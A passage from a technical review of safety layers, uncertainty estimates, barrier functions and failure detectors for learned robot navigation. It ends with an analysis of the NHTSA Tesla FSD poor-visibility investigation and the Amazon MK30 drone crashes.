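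The program also estimates the network's uncertainty by running it 100 times on the same input, randomly switching off about a fifth of the units each time. The average output becomes the correction, and the variance of each of its two components measures the uncertainty. The robot follows the rule alone with a probability equal to the larger variance. If the turning corrections have a standard deviation of 0.5 radians per second and theirs is the larger variance, that probability is 0.25, so the robot still applies the uncertain correction on about three steps out of four.

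In new simulated rooms, the robot reached the goal in 93% of runs with this switching, 87% without it, 87% with an end-to-end policy, and 80% with the rule alone. The rates are all close to multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests 15 runs each, so the differences are probably only one or two runs. The office tests are more informative. With switching, the robot completed both routes on which the end-to-end policy failed, in 211 and 223 seconds, while the rule alone took 256 and 422 seconds. Without switching, the robot failed in the narrow corridor on the second route.

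At best, the rule is guaranteed to avoid only obstacles that the laser detects, although Rana and colleagues describe it as a fallback that can be guaranteed not to collide. Koren and Borenstein's corridor crash shows that a potential field can fail even when the obstacles are detected. The correction also removed one of the rule's protections. The rule never commands a negative speed, but the sum of the rule's command and the correction can be negative. The robot learned to reverse out of corners, and this led it to back into walls.

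### A network that sets a planner's weights

*3D RL-DWA* (2026) uses a planner called the dynamic window approach to choose velocities by scoring short motions and picking the best. The simulated robot is a deformable capsule that travels through blood vessels and changes shape to fill them. A network takes 15, 25 or 50 laser distances and sets four weights between 0 and 1, for speed, steady direction, clearance and heading toward the goal. The planner uses these weights and the same distances to choose a velocity.

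On routes not used in training, the hybrid with 50 readings completed a median of 99% of the path. A network that set the velocity itself completed 46%, and a hand-written method that traces the centre of the vessel completed 44%. With 15 or 25 readings, the hand-written method failed in every trial because it couldn't reconstruct the vessel from so few points.

The developers then added random errors to the readings, with standard deviations of about 5%, 10% and 20% of the average distance.

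| Average share of path completed by the hybrid | 5% noise | 10% noise | 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 readings | 72.1% | 64.9% | 51.2% |
| 25 readings | 78.4% | 76.2% | 66.8% |
| 50 readings | 91.6% | 84.3% | 75.8% |

The hybrid's performance declined gradually in the noise test, but the test didn't include the other two methods, so it can't show that the planner made the hybrid robust. The results also don't include collision rates, and the robot can pass through the simulated vessel walls.

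The developers call the planner a structured filter between the learned policy and the robot's motion. It is a weak filter, because clearance is only one term in a weighted sum. Suppose one velocity heads for the goal but passes close to a wall, and scores 1 for speed, direction and heading but 0.1 for clearance. Another veers away from the wall and scores 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 on the same four terms. If every weight is 0.5, the totals are 1.55 and 1.50, so the planner picks the velocity near the wall. If the network raises the clearance weight to 1, the totals become 1.60 and 1.95, and the planner picks the velocity that veers away. But the network could also set the clearance weight to zero. It also controls the robot's shape directly, so the robot could expand into a wall without the planner checking that motion.

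*D3DWA* (Jooyandeh, Kobayashi and Uranishi, 2026) uses a related design that keeps the planner's collision check separate from the score. The network sets three scoring weights, including one for clearance, to 1, 2 or 3, and chooses whether the planner simulates motions over 2, 3, 4 or 5 seconds. Clearance therefore always has at least a seventh of the total weight. The robot reached the goal in all eight simulated environments, while the best fixed setting succeeded in six. It also completed three real obstacle layouts, with only one trial of each.

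### A learned layer that changes the command

In *REASAN* (2025), the safety layer is a neural network. A four-legged robot carries one lidar, and an estimator network turns the last 15 lidar frames into 180 distances, one every 2° around the robot. A navigation policy uses these distances to compute a proposed velocity. The safety layer uses the same distances to output a safer velocity, which a walking policy turns into leg movements. This whole process runs 50 times a second.

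The developers trained the safety layer by reinforcement learning, with random velocity commands and obstacles that moved toward the robot. It earned reward for following the command and lost 100 for each body part other than the feet that touched something. A smaller penalty depended on the time t until a collision in the direction of travel:

penalty = exp(−2t)

This is 0.37 at half a second and 0.02 at two seconds, so it matters only when an obstacle is close. Another penalty discouraged the robot from retreating when the command was already safe.

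In a simulated maze, the navigation policy and safety layer together reached the goal in 95% of runs. The safety layer alone, told to head for the goal, succeeded in 1%. In a dense field of still and moving obstacles, the full system succeeded in 79% of runs, and 20% ended early, presumably in a collision or fall. The simulator supplied the 180 distances directly in these tests, so estimator errors did not cause those failures.

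The developers also trained a more cautious safety layer to imitate a hand-written avoidance rule. Without a navigation policy, this layer succeeded in 99% of runs among sparse obstacles, compared with 91% for the standard layer. Among dense obstacles, only 7% of its runs ended early, compared with 18% for the standard layer, but 62% timed out. Either layer could be considered safer, depending on whether a stalled robot counts as a failure.

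The real robot crossed a small test area ten times in each of three layouts at up to 2 m/s without a collision. It had trouble with obstacles outside the lidar's view or the training data. The lidar sits above the robot's head and covers little of the ground nearby. The robot avoided obstacles as low as 0.34 m but not one of 0.3 m, which the lidar couldn't detect. An overhanging box also made the robot fall. According to the developers, the box was outside the safety layer's training distribution.

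*SEA-Nav* later reported less favourable results for *REASAN*. On a real obstacle course, *REASAN* reached the goal in four of ten trials and hit something in all ten. In three other scenes it succeeded nine times out of ten. The testers were promoting a rival system and had retrained *REASAN* with their own settings, so the results may understate what the original can do. They still show that ten clean crossings in one test area are weak evidence of how a system will perform in another.

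### Two components with one blind spot

A second component is most useful if it works when the policy doesn't. Suppose that a policy with an accurate scan issues a dangerous command at one in 100 obstacles in its path, and the safety layer misses one in 100 of those commands. If the two fail independently, the robot hits one obstacle in 10,000. Now suppose that the lidar misses one obstacle in 1,000 altogether, so neither component can react to it. The collision rate becomes

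0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0011

which is eleven times as high. Making the safety layer ten times as reliable would lower the rate only to about 0.00101, because nearly all the remaining collisions come from the lidar.

In all three hybrid designs, the components share an input, so a fault in that input can affect both. The rule and the correction in *Residual Reactive Navigation* read the same laser, the network and the planner in *3D RL-DWA* use the same distances, and both policies that choose a velocity in *REASAN* depend on the same estimator.

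Even a perfect collision check can't compensate for an obstacle missing from the scan. For example, a crate 0.4 m wide might sit in the middle of a 2 m wide aisle between two shelves, too low for the lidar to detect. The planner rejects every velocity that would bring the robot's centre within 0.2 m of a scan point. A path down the middle stays 1 m from both shelves, so the planner accepts it, and the robot hits the crate even though the program contains no error.

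The scoring also makes the planner favour the middle path, which leads into the crate. The robot could instead pass halfway between the crate and the left shelf, with its centre 0.4 m from each. But according to the scan, the middle path has more clearance, at least as much progress and the same speed. Jooyandeh and colleagues score motions on exactly these three criteria with positive weights, so no choice of weights could make the planner prefer the left side. Even if the network had a camera that showed the crate, it couldn't steer the robot around the crate by changing the weights.

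A proof that the planner never accepts a colliding velocity therefore applies only to the measured scene. Extending it to the real scene requires an assumption about the sensor, for example that every obstacle appears in the scan within 5 cm of its true position. Glass, low crates and dead lidars violate that assumption. A safety layer with its own sensor, such as a bumper or a sonar, would be much less likely to fail at the same time as the policy.

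### Barrier functions and a margin for sensor error

A control barrier function is a formula for how far the robot is from danger. If a robot must stay at least 0.3 m from a wall, the function h can be its distance d from the wall minus 0.3. The safety layer allows only commands that satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

and then picks the allowed command closest to the policy's. For a robot driving straight at the wall, the condition becomes a speed limit:

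v ≤ α × (d − 0.3)

With α at 1 per second, the speed limit is 1 m/s at a distance of 1.3 m, 0.2 m/s at 0.5 m and zero at 0.3 m, so the robot can slow down smoothly but never get closer than 0.3 m.

*SEA-Nav* (2026) trains a policy together with a layer of this kind. In its hardest simulated rooms, the full system succeeded in 90% of runs and collided in 5%. A version trained without the layer succeeded in 74% and collided in 12%, so the layer clearly helped when the readings were good. But the learned policy also chooses α, so it partly controls how strict its own safety layer is. In the wall example, raising α from 1 to 5 would let the robot drive five times as fast at the same distance. The developers say the layer gives no certified guarantee, partly because of sensor noise.

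In the wall example, if the sensor overstates the distance by 0.1 m, the robot stops 0.2 m from the wall instead of 0.3 m. If it overstates it by 0.4 m, the robot hits the wall. To prevent this, Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, tighten the condition by

ε × (A + B × size of the command)

where ε is the largest possible error in the robot's estimated state. A and B measure how quickly the terms in the barrier condition can change as that state changes. For the straight wall, A equals α and B is zero, so the speed limit becomes

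v ≤ α × (measured distance − 0.3 − ε)

The layer in effect treats the wall as ε closer than the sensor indicates. Near a post, B is not zero, because a position error also affects the direction to the post. At half a metre, a sideways error of 0.1 m changes that direction by about 11°. A robot meant to pass the post could be moving toward it, and it needs a larger margin the faster it moves.

Dean and colleagues prove that this margin keeps the robot safe as long as the error never exceeds ε and there is always a command that satisfies the condition. They tested it on a simulated Segway. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, extended the method and used it on a real Segway that estimated its state with a stereo camera.

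### What the margin costs in a narrow gap

The narrowest passage in *SEA-Nav*'s real tests was 0.6 m wide, and its layer aims to keep the centre of the robot 0.2 m from every obstacle. That layer doesn't include a measurement margin. If it applied one to each wall, the gap would have to be at least

0.4 + 2ε

metres wide. An error bound of 5 cm requires a gap of 0.5 m, and a bound of 20 cm requires 0.8 m. At 10 cm, the 0.6 m passage is only just wide enough. Above that, no command satisfies the conditions for both walls, not even standing still, although the robot's body is only 0.31 m wide and would fit.

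The program must still output a command. Dean and colleagues note that engineers often let it break the condition slightly, at a high penalty, so that a solution always exists. This keeps the robot running but gives up the guarantee. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) takes a related approach with adjustable margins. For small errors, it guarantees that the robot stays in the original safe region. For larger errors, it guarantees only that the robot stays in a bigger region, which includes some positions the designer had ruled out. Larger margins strengthen the theoretical guarantee, but very large ones make the commands fluctuate drastically in response to tiny changes in the robot's state.

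Other methods look for one command that is safe in every position the robot might occupy. This can be far too cautious when an obstacle is straight ahead. If the robot could be slightly to the left or right of a post, the safe direction to turn depends on which side it is on, so the safety layer may find no command that gets the robot past.

In *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, Rober, Jia and How (2026) propose a safety layer that assumes the worst case only for the part of the safety condition that doesn't depend on the command. The layer uses the estimated position to work out how a command will affect the robot's safety. This lets the robot commit to passing a post on one side. The program can then check whether the chosen command is safe for every possible position, but the check won't always succeed.

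In a second version, a network learns the size of the margin. It is first trained to reproduce the worst-case calculation, then trained further in simulation to shrink the margin wherever the robot has room to spare. This version has no formal guarantee. In simulation, both versions prevented collisions where other methods either crashed or were too cautious. A real four-legged robot whose position estimate drifted collided when using a standard barrier function, but got through the obstacles with the learned margin.

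These margins allow for bounded errors in the state estimate, but none of them covers the crate in the aisle, because an obstacle missing from the scan has no barrier function. The theory also doesn't cover a dead camera, because Dean and colleagues assume that each reading corresponds to only one state of the robot.

### A detector that chooses a recovery

*InFeR* (2025) detects images unlike those in the policy's training data and then picks a recovery move, without trying to prove that a command is safe. The paper applies it to two camera-based policies trained by imitation: DECISION, which follows paths, and GNM, which drives toward a place shown in a goal image.

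They retrained each policy so that it summarises an image as a set of bell curves, each with a mean μ and a variance σ². Training rewards good imitation but adds a penalty for curves that differ from a standard one with mean 0 and variance 1. The same penalty later serves as the alarm score:

score = ½ × sum of (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

If σ² is 1, a curve with a mean of 0.5 adds 0.125 to the score, and one with a mean of 3 adds 4.5. Familiar images should score low because training pushed their summaries toward the standard curve. Training didn't do this for unfamiliar images, so they tend to score higher.

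When the score crosses a threshold, the program works out which parts of the image raised it most. If they are on one side, the robot turns toward the other. Otherwise, it backs up by replaying its recent commands in reverse. If the score stays high after a set number of attempts, the robot stops and calls for help.

The developers tested four types of failure on a real four-legged robot with three cameras: sensor failure (simulated with black images), blocked paths (including dead ends and local minima), moving obstacles that suddenly appear nearby, and goal images of places the robot can't reach. For each policy, they ran 20 trials of each failure type that applied, counting dead ends and local minima separately. In the table, "handled" means the robot recovered or, where recovery was impossible, correctly called for help. The time runs from the first alarm to that outcome.

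| Failure | DECISION: detected / handled | Average time | GNM: detected / handled | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black camera images | 100% / 100% | 5.0 s | 100% / 100% | 10.0 s |
| Dead end | 100% / 95% | 11.3 s | Not tested | – |
| Local minimum | 100% / 75% | 7.3 s | Not tested | – |
| Nearby moving obstacle | 90% / 85% | 2.2 s | 90% / 70% | 8.6 s |
| Unreachable goal image | Not tested | – | 100% / 95% | 15.3 s |

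Choosing recovery moves based on the image clearly helped with obstacles. When DECISION's robot chose them at random, it handled only 55% of local minima and 55% of moving obstacles. With black images, random moves did just as well, because the robot was supposed to give up and call for help.

Twenty detections in 20 trials are compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 86%. Black images are also easy to detect. If a camera froze on its last good frame, the image would still look familiar, so the score would probably stay low.

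The delay before the call for help is a more serious weakness. The program doesn't identify the type of failure, so with black images the robot spent 5 or 10 seconds turning or backing up without vision before it halted. Replaying old commands in reverse is reasonable if nothing has changed behind the robot, but a person may have stepped into its path. A hand-written check for all-black frames could halt the robot immediately.

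### False alarms

The developers ran the detector on recordings of normal driving, cut into segments of equal length. They chose an acceptable false-alarm rate and set the threshold so that normal segments would cross it no more often than that. This works only if the new surroundings resemble those in the recordings.

Even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms, because real failures are rare. Suppose that 5% of normal segments trigger an alarm and one segment in 1,000 contains a real failure, which the detector always catches. Every 1,000 segments would then produce about 50 false alarms and one real one. An operator who checked every alarm would soon come to expect false ones. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would catch some real failures later or miss them.

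In a test on 180 recordings, half of them normal, the DECISION version separated failures from normal driving better than the other detectors, but it sometimes raised an alarm too early near chairs and tables. Each false alarm can also make the robot turn or retreat. In some local minima, the program picked out the wrong part of the image and steered the robot back into the trap.

On ordinary driving tasks, the modified DECISION policy succeeded as often as the original in one test (90%) and less often in another (80% compared with 90%). This small difference could equally have come from the retraining or from false alarms. In a longer demonstration, the robot recovered from three failures and completed a 300 m route through a building and a park without human help.

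### When stopping is unsafe

Halting is a sensible last resort for a slow robot on a level floor. Wisniewski and colleagues called it safe in the Cranfield maze, but that maze had no moving obstacles.

*REASAN* tested a robot that had to hold its position while two to four obstacles repeatedly crossed that spot. The robot had to step aside to avoid being hit and then return, and it succeeded in 66% of runs. In *InFeR*'s trials with moving obstacles, the GNM version took an average of 8.6 seconds from the alarm to a successful recovery. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s covers about 13 m in that time. The robot reacts well before it has fully recovered, but calling for help would be far too slow to prevent a collision.

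The risk of stopping also depends on the robot's body and location. A walking robot that freezes halfway through a step on a staircase can fall. A drone can't stop by cutting its motors, and it needs an estimate of its own motion to hover in one place, which may come from the camera that has just failed. A vehicle that halts on a level crossing is in more danger than one that keeps moving slowly.

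The designer has to choose a fallback for each situation before a sensor fails, and check that the robot can carry it out with the sensors that remain. A drone with a working height sensor could descend, but it would need another way to tell whether the ground below was clear.

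## Crashes of deployed vehicles in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers and brakes a car using cameras, but the human driver has to supervise it and take over when it can't drive safely. The car therefore has to warn the driver in time if glare or fog spoils the camera images. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating crashes in which that warning may have come too late or not at all.

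### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

The investigation began on 17 October 2024 and initially covered four crashes. In each, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash involved a reported injury. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, on CarComplaints.com, identifies the car in the fatal crash as a 2021 Model Y and the other three as Model 3s.

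On 18 March 2026 NHTSA closed this first phase and moved to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. By then it had identified nine crashes, still with one death and one reported injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) found that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

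The engineering analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2,410,002 in the first phase. In the document opening the analysis, NHTSA adds six recent incidents that may be related.

The investigation also became narrower. In 2024 NHTSA was asking whether FSD detected poor visibility and responded to it appropriately. It now alleges a defect in the "degradation detection system", the part of FSD that should detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. This system does a similar job to *InFeR*'s failure detector, except that the driver has to carry out the recovery.

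### How early a warning has to come

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, contains 24 numbered requests to Tesla. In several of them, NHTSA asks how long FSD takes to recognise an obscured view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. For each crash, NHTSA also asks for the speed at impact and the time between the last visibility alert and the collision.

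Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (67 mph) toward a stopped vehicle hidden by glare. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², the car covers 45 m before braking and another 64 m while stopping. The driver therefore needs the alert at least 109 m before the stopped vehicle, which is about 3.6 seconds away at 30 m/s. A detector that correctly recognises the glare only one second before impact doesn't give the driver time to stop.

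The letter asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections and the unnecessary braking they cause, and whether those changes made the system miss more real cases. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver looking away from the screen could miss a silent alert, even if it came early.

In its first letter, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), NHTSA also suggested that some drivers may not have known they were responsible for deciding where and when conditions were suitable for FSD. In its 2026 letter, the agency listed public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asked whether they were accurate. One was Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", made in reply to a post about its difficulties in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Tesla tells drivers on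 its website that the system needs active supervision and doesn't make the car autonomous, according to Good Morning America's *Tesla self-driving crash reports prompt NHTSA investigation*.

### Tesla's account and its software changes

Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and introduced the degradation detection system as part of that change. Tesla started work on an update on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash.

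Tesla told NHTSA that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it, but not that it would have prevented them. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

Tesla also said in an April 2025 earnings call that a change to how FSD uses camera data, called "direct photon counting", eliminates the degradation that glare causes. Tesla was asked in the July 2026 letter for a technical description of the technique, test results and a list of the cars that have it. Glare was only one of the conditions in the crashes, and Tesla's statement doesn't establish that the technique would help with fog or dust, which can block light from an obstacle before it reaches the camera.

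Another request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The letter doesn't describe the document's contents.

Much of Tesla's evidence is not public. Tesla asked NHTSA in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) to keep marked parts of its first response confidential permanently, including its assessment of a field incident and its analysis of how effective FSD is. It argued that competitors could use the material to improve their products. A later response has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

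The engineering analysis was still open in August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to complete eight of its answers, including those on the individual crashes, software changes and the radar document. The remaining answers, including those on mileage and the detector's training data, were due on 12 August.

### How much of FSD is learned

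NHTSA's public documents don't establish that FSD is an end-to-end policy. They describe cameras and software that detect the road, vehicles and pedestrians and then project a path. This description fits both a single network that turns images into commands and a learned detector followed by a hand-written planner. In a post that NHTSA quotes, Tesla credits "real-world AI" with helping FSD adapt to unexpected situations, but that claim doesn't describe how the system is built.

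The controller's design may also have differed between crashes. The investigation covers every version of FSD, and investigators asked in the July letter which version each car was running. Even firm evidence about the current version wouldn't show what kind of controller was in use in November 2023.

There is better evidence that the warning system uses machine learning, because NHTSA asks for the training, validation and test data behind two of the system's components, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It also asks how many examples include fog, glare or airborne dust, and how often each component raises a false alarm or misses a real problem. If dust clouds were rare in the training data, a dusty image could be out of distribution for the component that should recognise it. Tesla's answers could confirm or rule this out.

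### Two delivery drones that shut down in the air

Two Amazon delivery drones crashed in December 2024 after faulty altitude readings caused their software to register a landing. These were failures of altitude sensing, not obstacle avoidance, but they are useful for comparison because the known details suggest that a simple landing check, rather than a learned policy, was responsible.

Both drones were MK30s on test flights at Pendleton, Oregon, on 16 December. SupplyChainBrain's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes*, which carries Bloomberg's report, describes how the first drone dropped its package, returned to its landing pad, and then cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet (66 m). Four minutes later, the second did the same at 183 feet (56 m).

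The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, attributed the loss of power to an improper altitude indication from a recent software update. This finding is in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a third-party copy of the NTSB record for one of the drones. DroneDJ (2025) reports that the NTSB also told the New York Post that the drones had wrongly registered a landing.

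The role of rain is disputed. According to Bloomberg's account of NTSB documents, the update made the drones' lidar more sensitive, and rain then caused false readings. But Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. There is no mention of rain or lidar in the copied record, which lists the weather as suitable for visual flight. That doesn't exclude light rain. The faulty altitude indication and the software update are well supported, but the rain explanation isn't.

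An earlier model, the MK27, had two metal prongs called squat switches that closed when the drone landed. A source told Bloomberg that the MK27's software originally confirmed a landing only when two of its three sensors agreed, according to Futurism. If the third sensor was the lidar, a false lidar reading in flight would not have been enough to confirm a landing. For example, if each switch had a one-in-1,000 chance of sticking closed, at least one would be stuck in about one in 500 cases, so a false lidar reading would shut down the drone about that often, compared with every time for a drone that relied on the lidar alone.

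Amazon had removed the switches from the MK30, and a software check might have partly compensated for their absence. A drone in free fall takes about 3.7 seconds to drop 66 m, so a program could reject an altitude reading that jumped from 66 m to zero in a fraction of a second. The published NTSB finding doesn't include the sequence of readings, so it is unclear whether such a check would have caught this error.

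Amazon paused its commercial drone deliveries in January 2025 to change the software, although it told GeekWire that the Pendleton crashes were not the primary reason. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, approved changes to the altitude-sensing systems on 12 March. According to Claims Journal (2025), Amazon said it now used multiple sensor inputs to prevent a bad lidar reading from causing an accident, but declined to explain how. Amazon had separately warned that dust near Phoenix could, in extremely rare cases, lead to inaccurate altitude data.

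### Why the records don't give a failure rate

The Tesla and Amazon records show that sensing failures contribute to crashes outside the laboratory, whereas most of the evidence from robots comes from simulators or short trials. But nine crashes can't show how often FSD fails in poor visibility without the number of miles it drove in those conditions.

Tesla's total mileage is not enough to calculate a crash rate for poor visibility. According to one of the Tesla posts in NHTSA's letter, the global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or about 206 million miles a day. That figure includes driving with and without FSD, in all weather. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode, which would separate FSD from manual driving. But it hasn't asked Tesla to divide the miles by visibility, so even a complete answer would not give a crash rate for fog or glare.

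Even with the right mileage, the estimate would be rough. If crashes occur independently, a count of nine is compatible with a long-run average of about 4 to 17 over the same distance. The count may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

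NHTSA also changed its definition of a relevant crash. Its first letter included any crash in poor visibility if FSD had been engaged during the previous 30 seconds, and its 2026 letter shortened this to 15 seconds. Both definitions exclude conditions the car can clear, such as ordinary rain that the wipers remove, so the nine crashes don't measure performance in bad weather generally.

News reports can't easily fill these gaps. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe further deaths reported in federal filings and question how much the public can learn from the redacted records. Their count includes Autopilot, another Tesla driver-assistance system, so combining that count with the nine crashes would mix different systems and possibly conditions.

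A failure rate would also need a baseline, such as the crash rate of similar cars that people drove through the same conditions without FSD, because human drivers also crash in glare and fog. During its earlier investigation of Autopilot, NHTSA collected production and field data from other manufacturers with similar systems. Such data can help with a comparison if the cars, roads and reporting methods are alike. But supervision complicates any comparison, because whether an FSD error leads to a crash can depend on whether the driver is attentive enough to prevent it.

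### What the crashes reveal about the cause

Even a high crash rate wouldn't show that learning caused the crashes. In thick dust, the camera images might not contain enough information for any controller to detect the car ahead. In milder glare, they might contain enough, but the software might fail to use it. In either case, the warning system could have prevented the crash by alerting the driver sooner. A hand-written program using the same cameras could also have failed, as Mishkin and colleagues' mapping system did when it lost its depth camera.

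OECD's *Amazon Drone Incident* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, attributes the Pendleton crashes to an "AI malfunction". The NTSB attributed them to an altitude indication and a software update, and its finding doesn't mention a learned component. Anyone who counts database entries as evidence about machine learning could therefore include a failure that a hand-written landing check may have caused. The two drones also crashed four minutes apart, apparently for the same reason, so the crashes are not two independent measurements of reliability.

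Recordings from the Tesla crashes could narrow down the cause. NHTSA has requested the videos, the vehicle data and drawings of FSD's planned path. If the car ahead was visible in the images but absent from FSD's reconstruction of the scene, the software failed to use information it had. If the car wasn't visible, a radar or an earlier warning would have been more useful than a better driving policy. Engineers could also run the same images through other detection systems, learned and hand-written, and compare how soon each detected the car.
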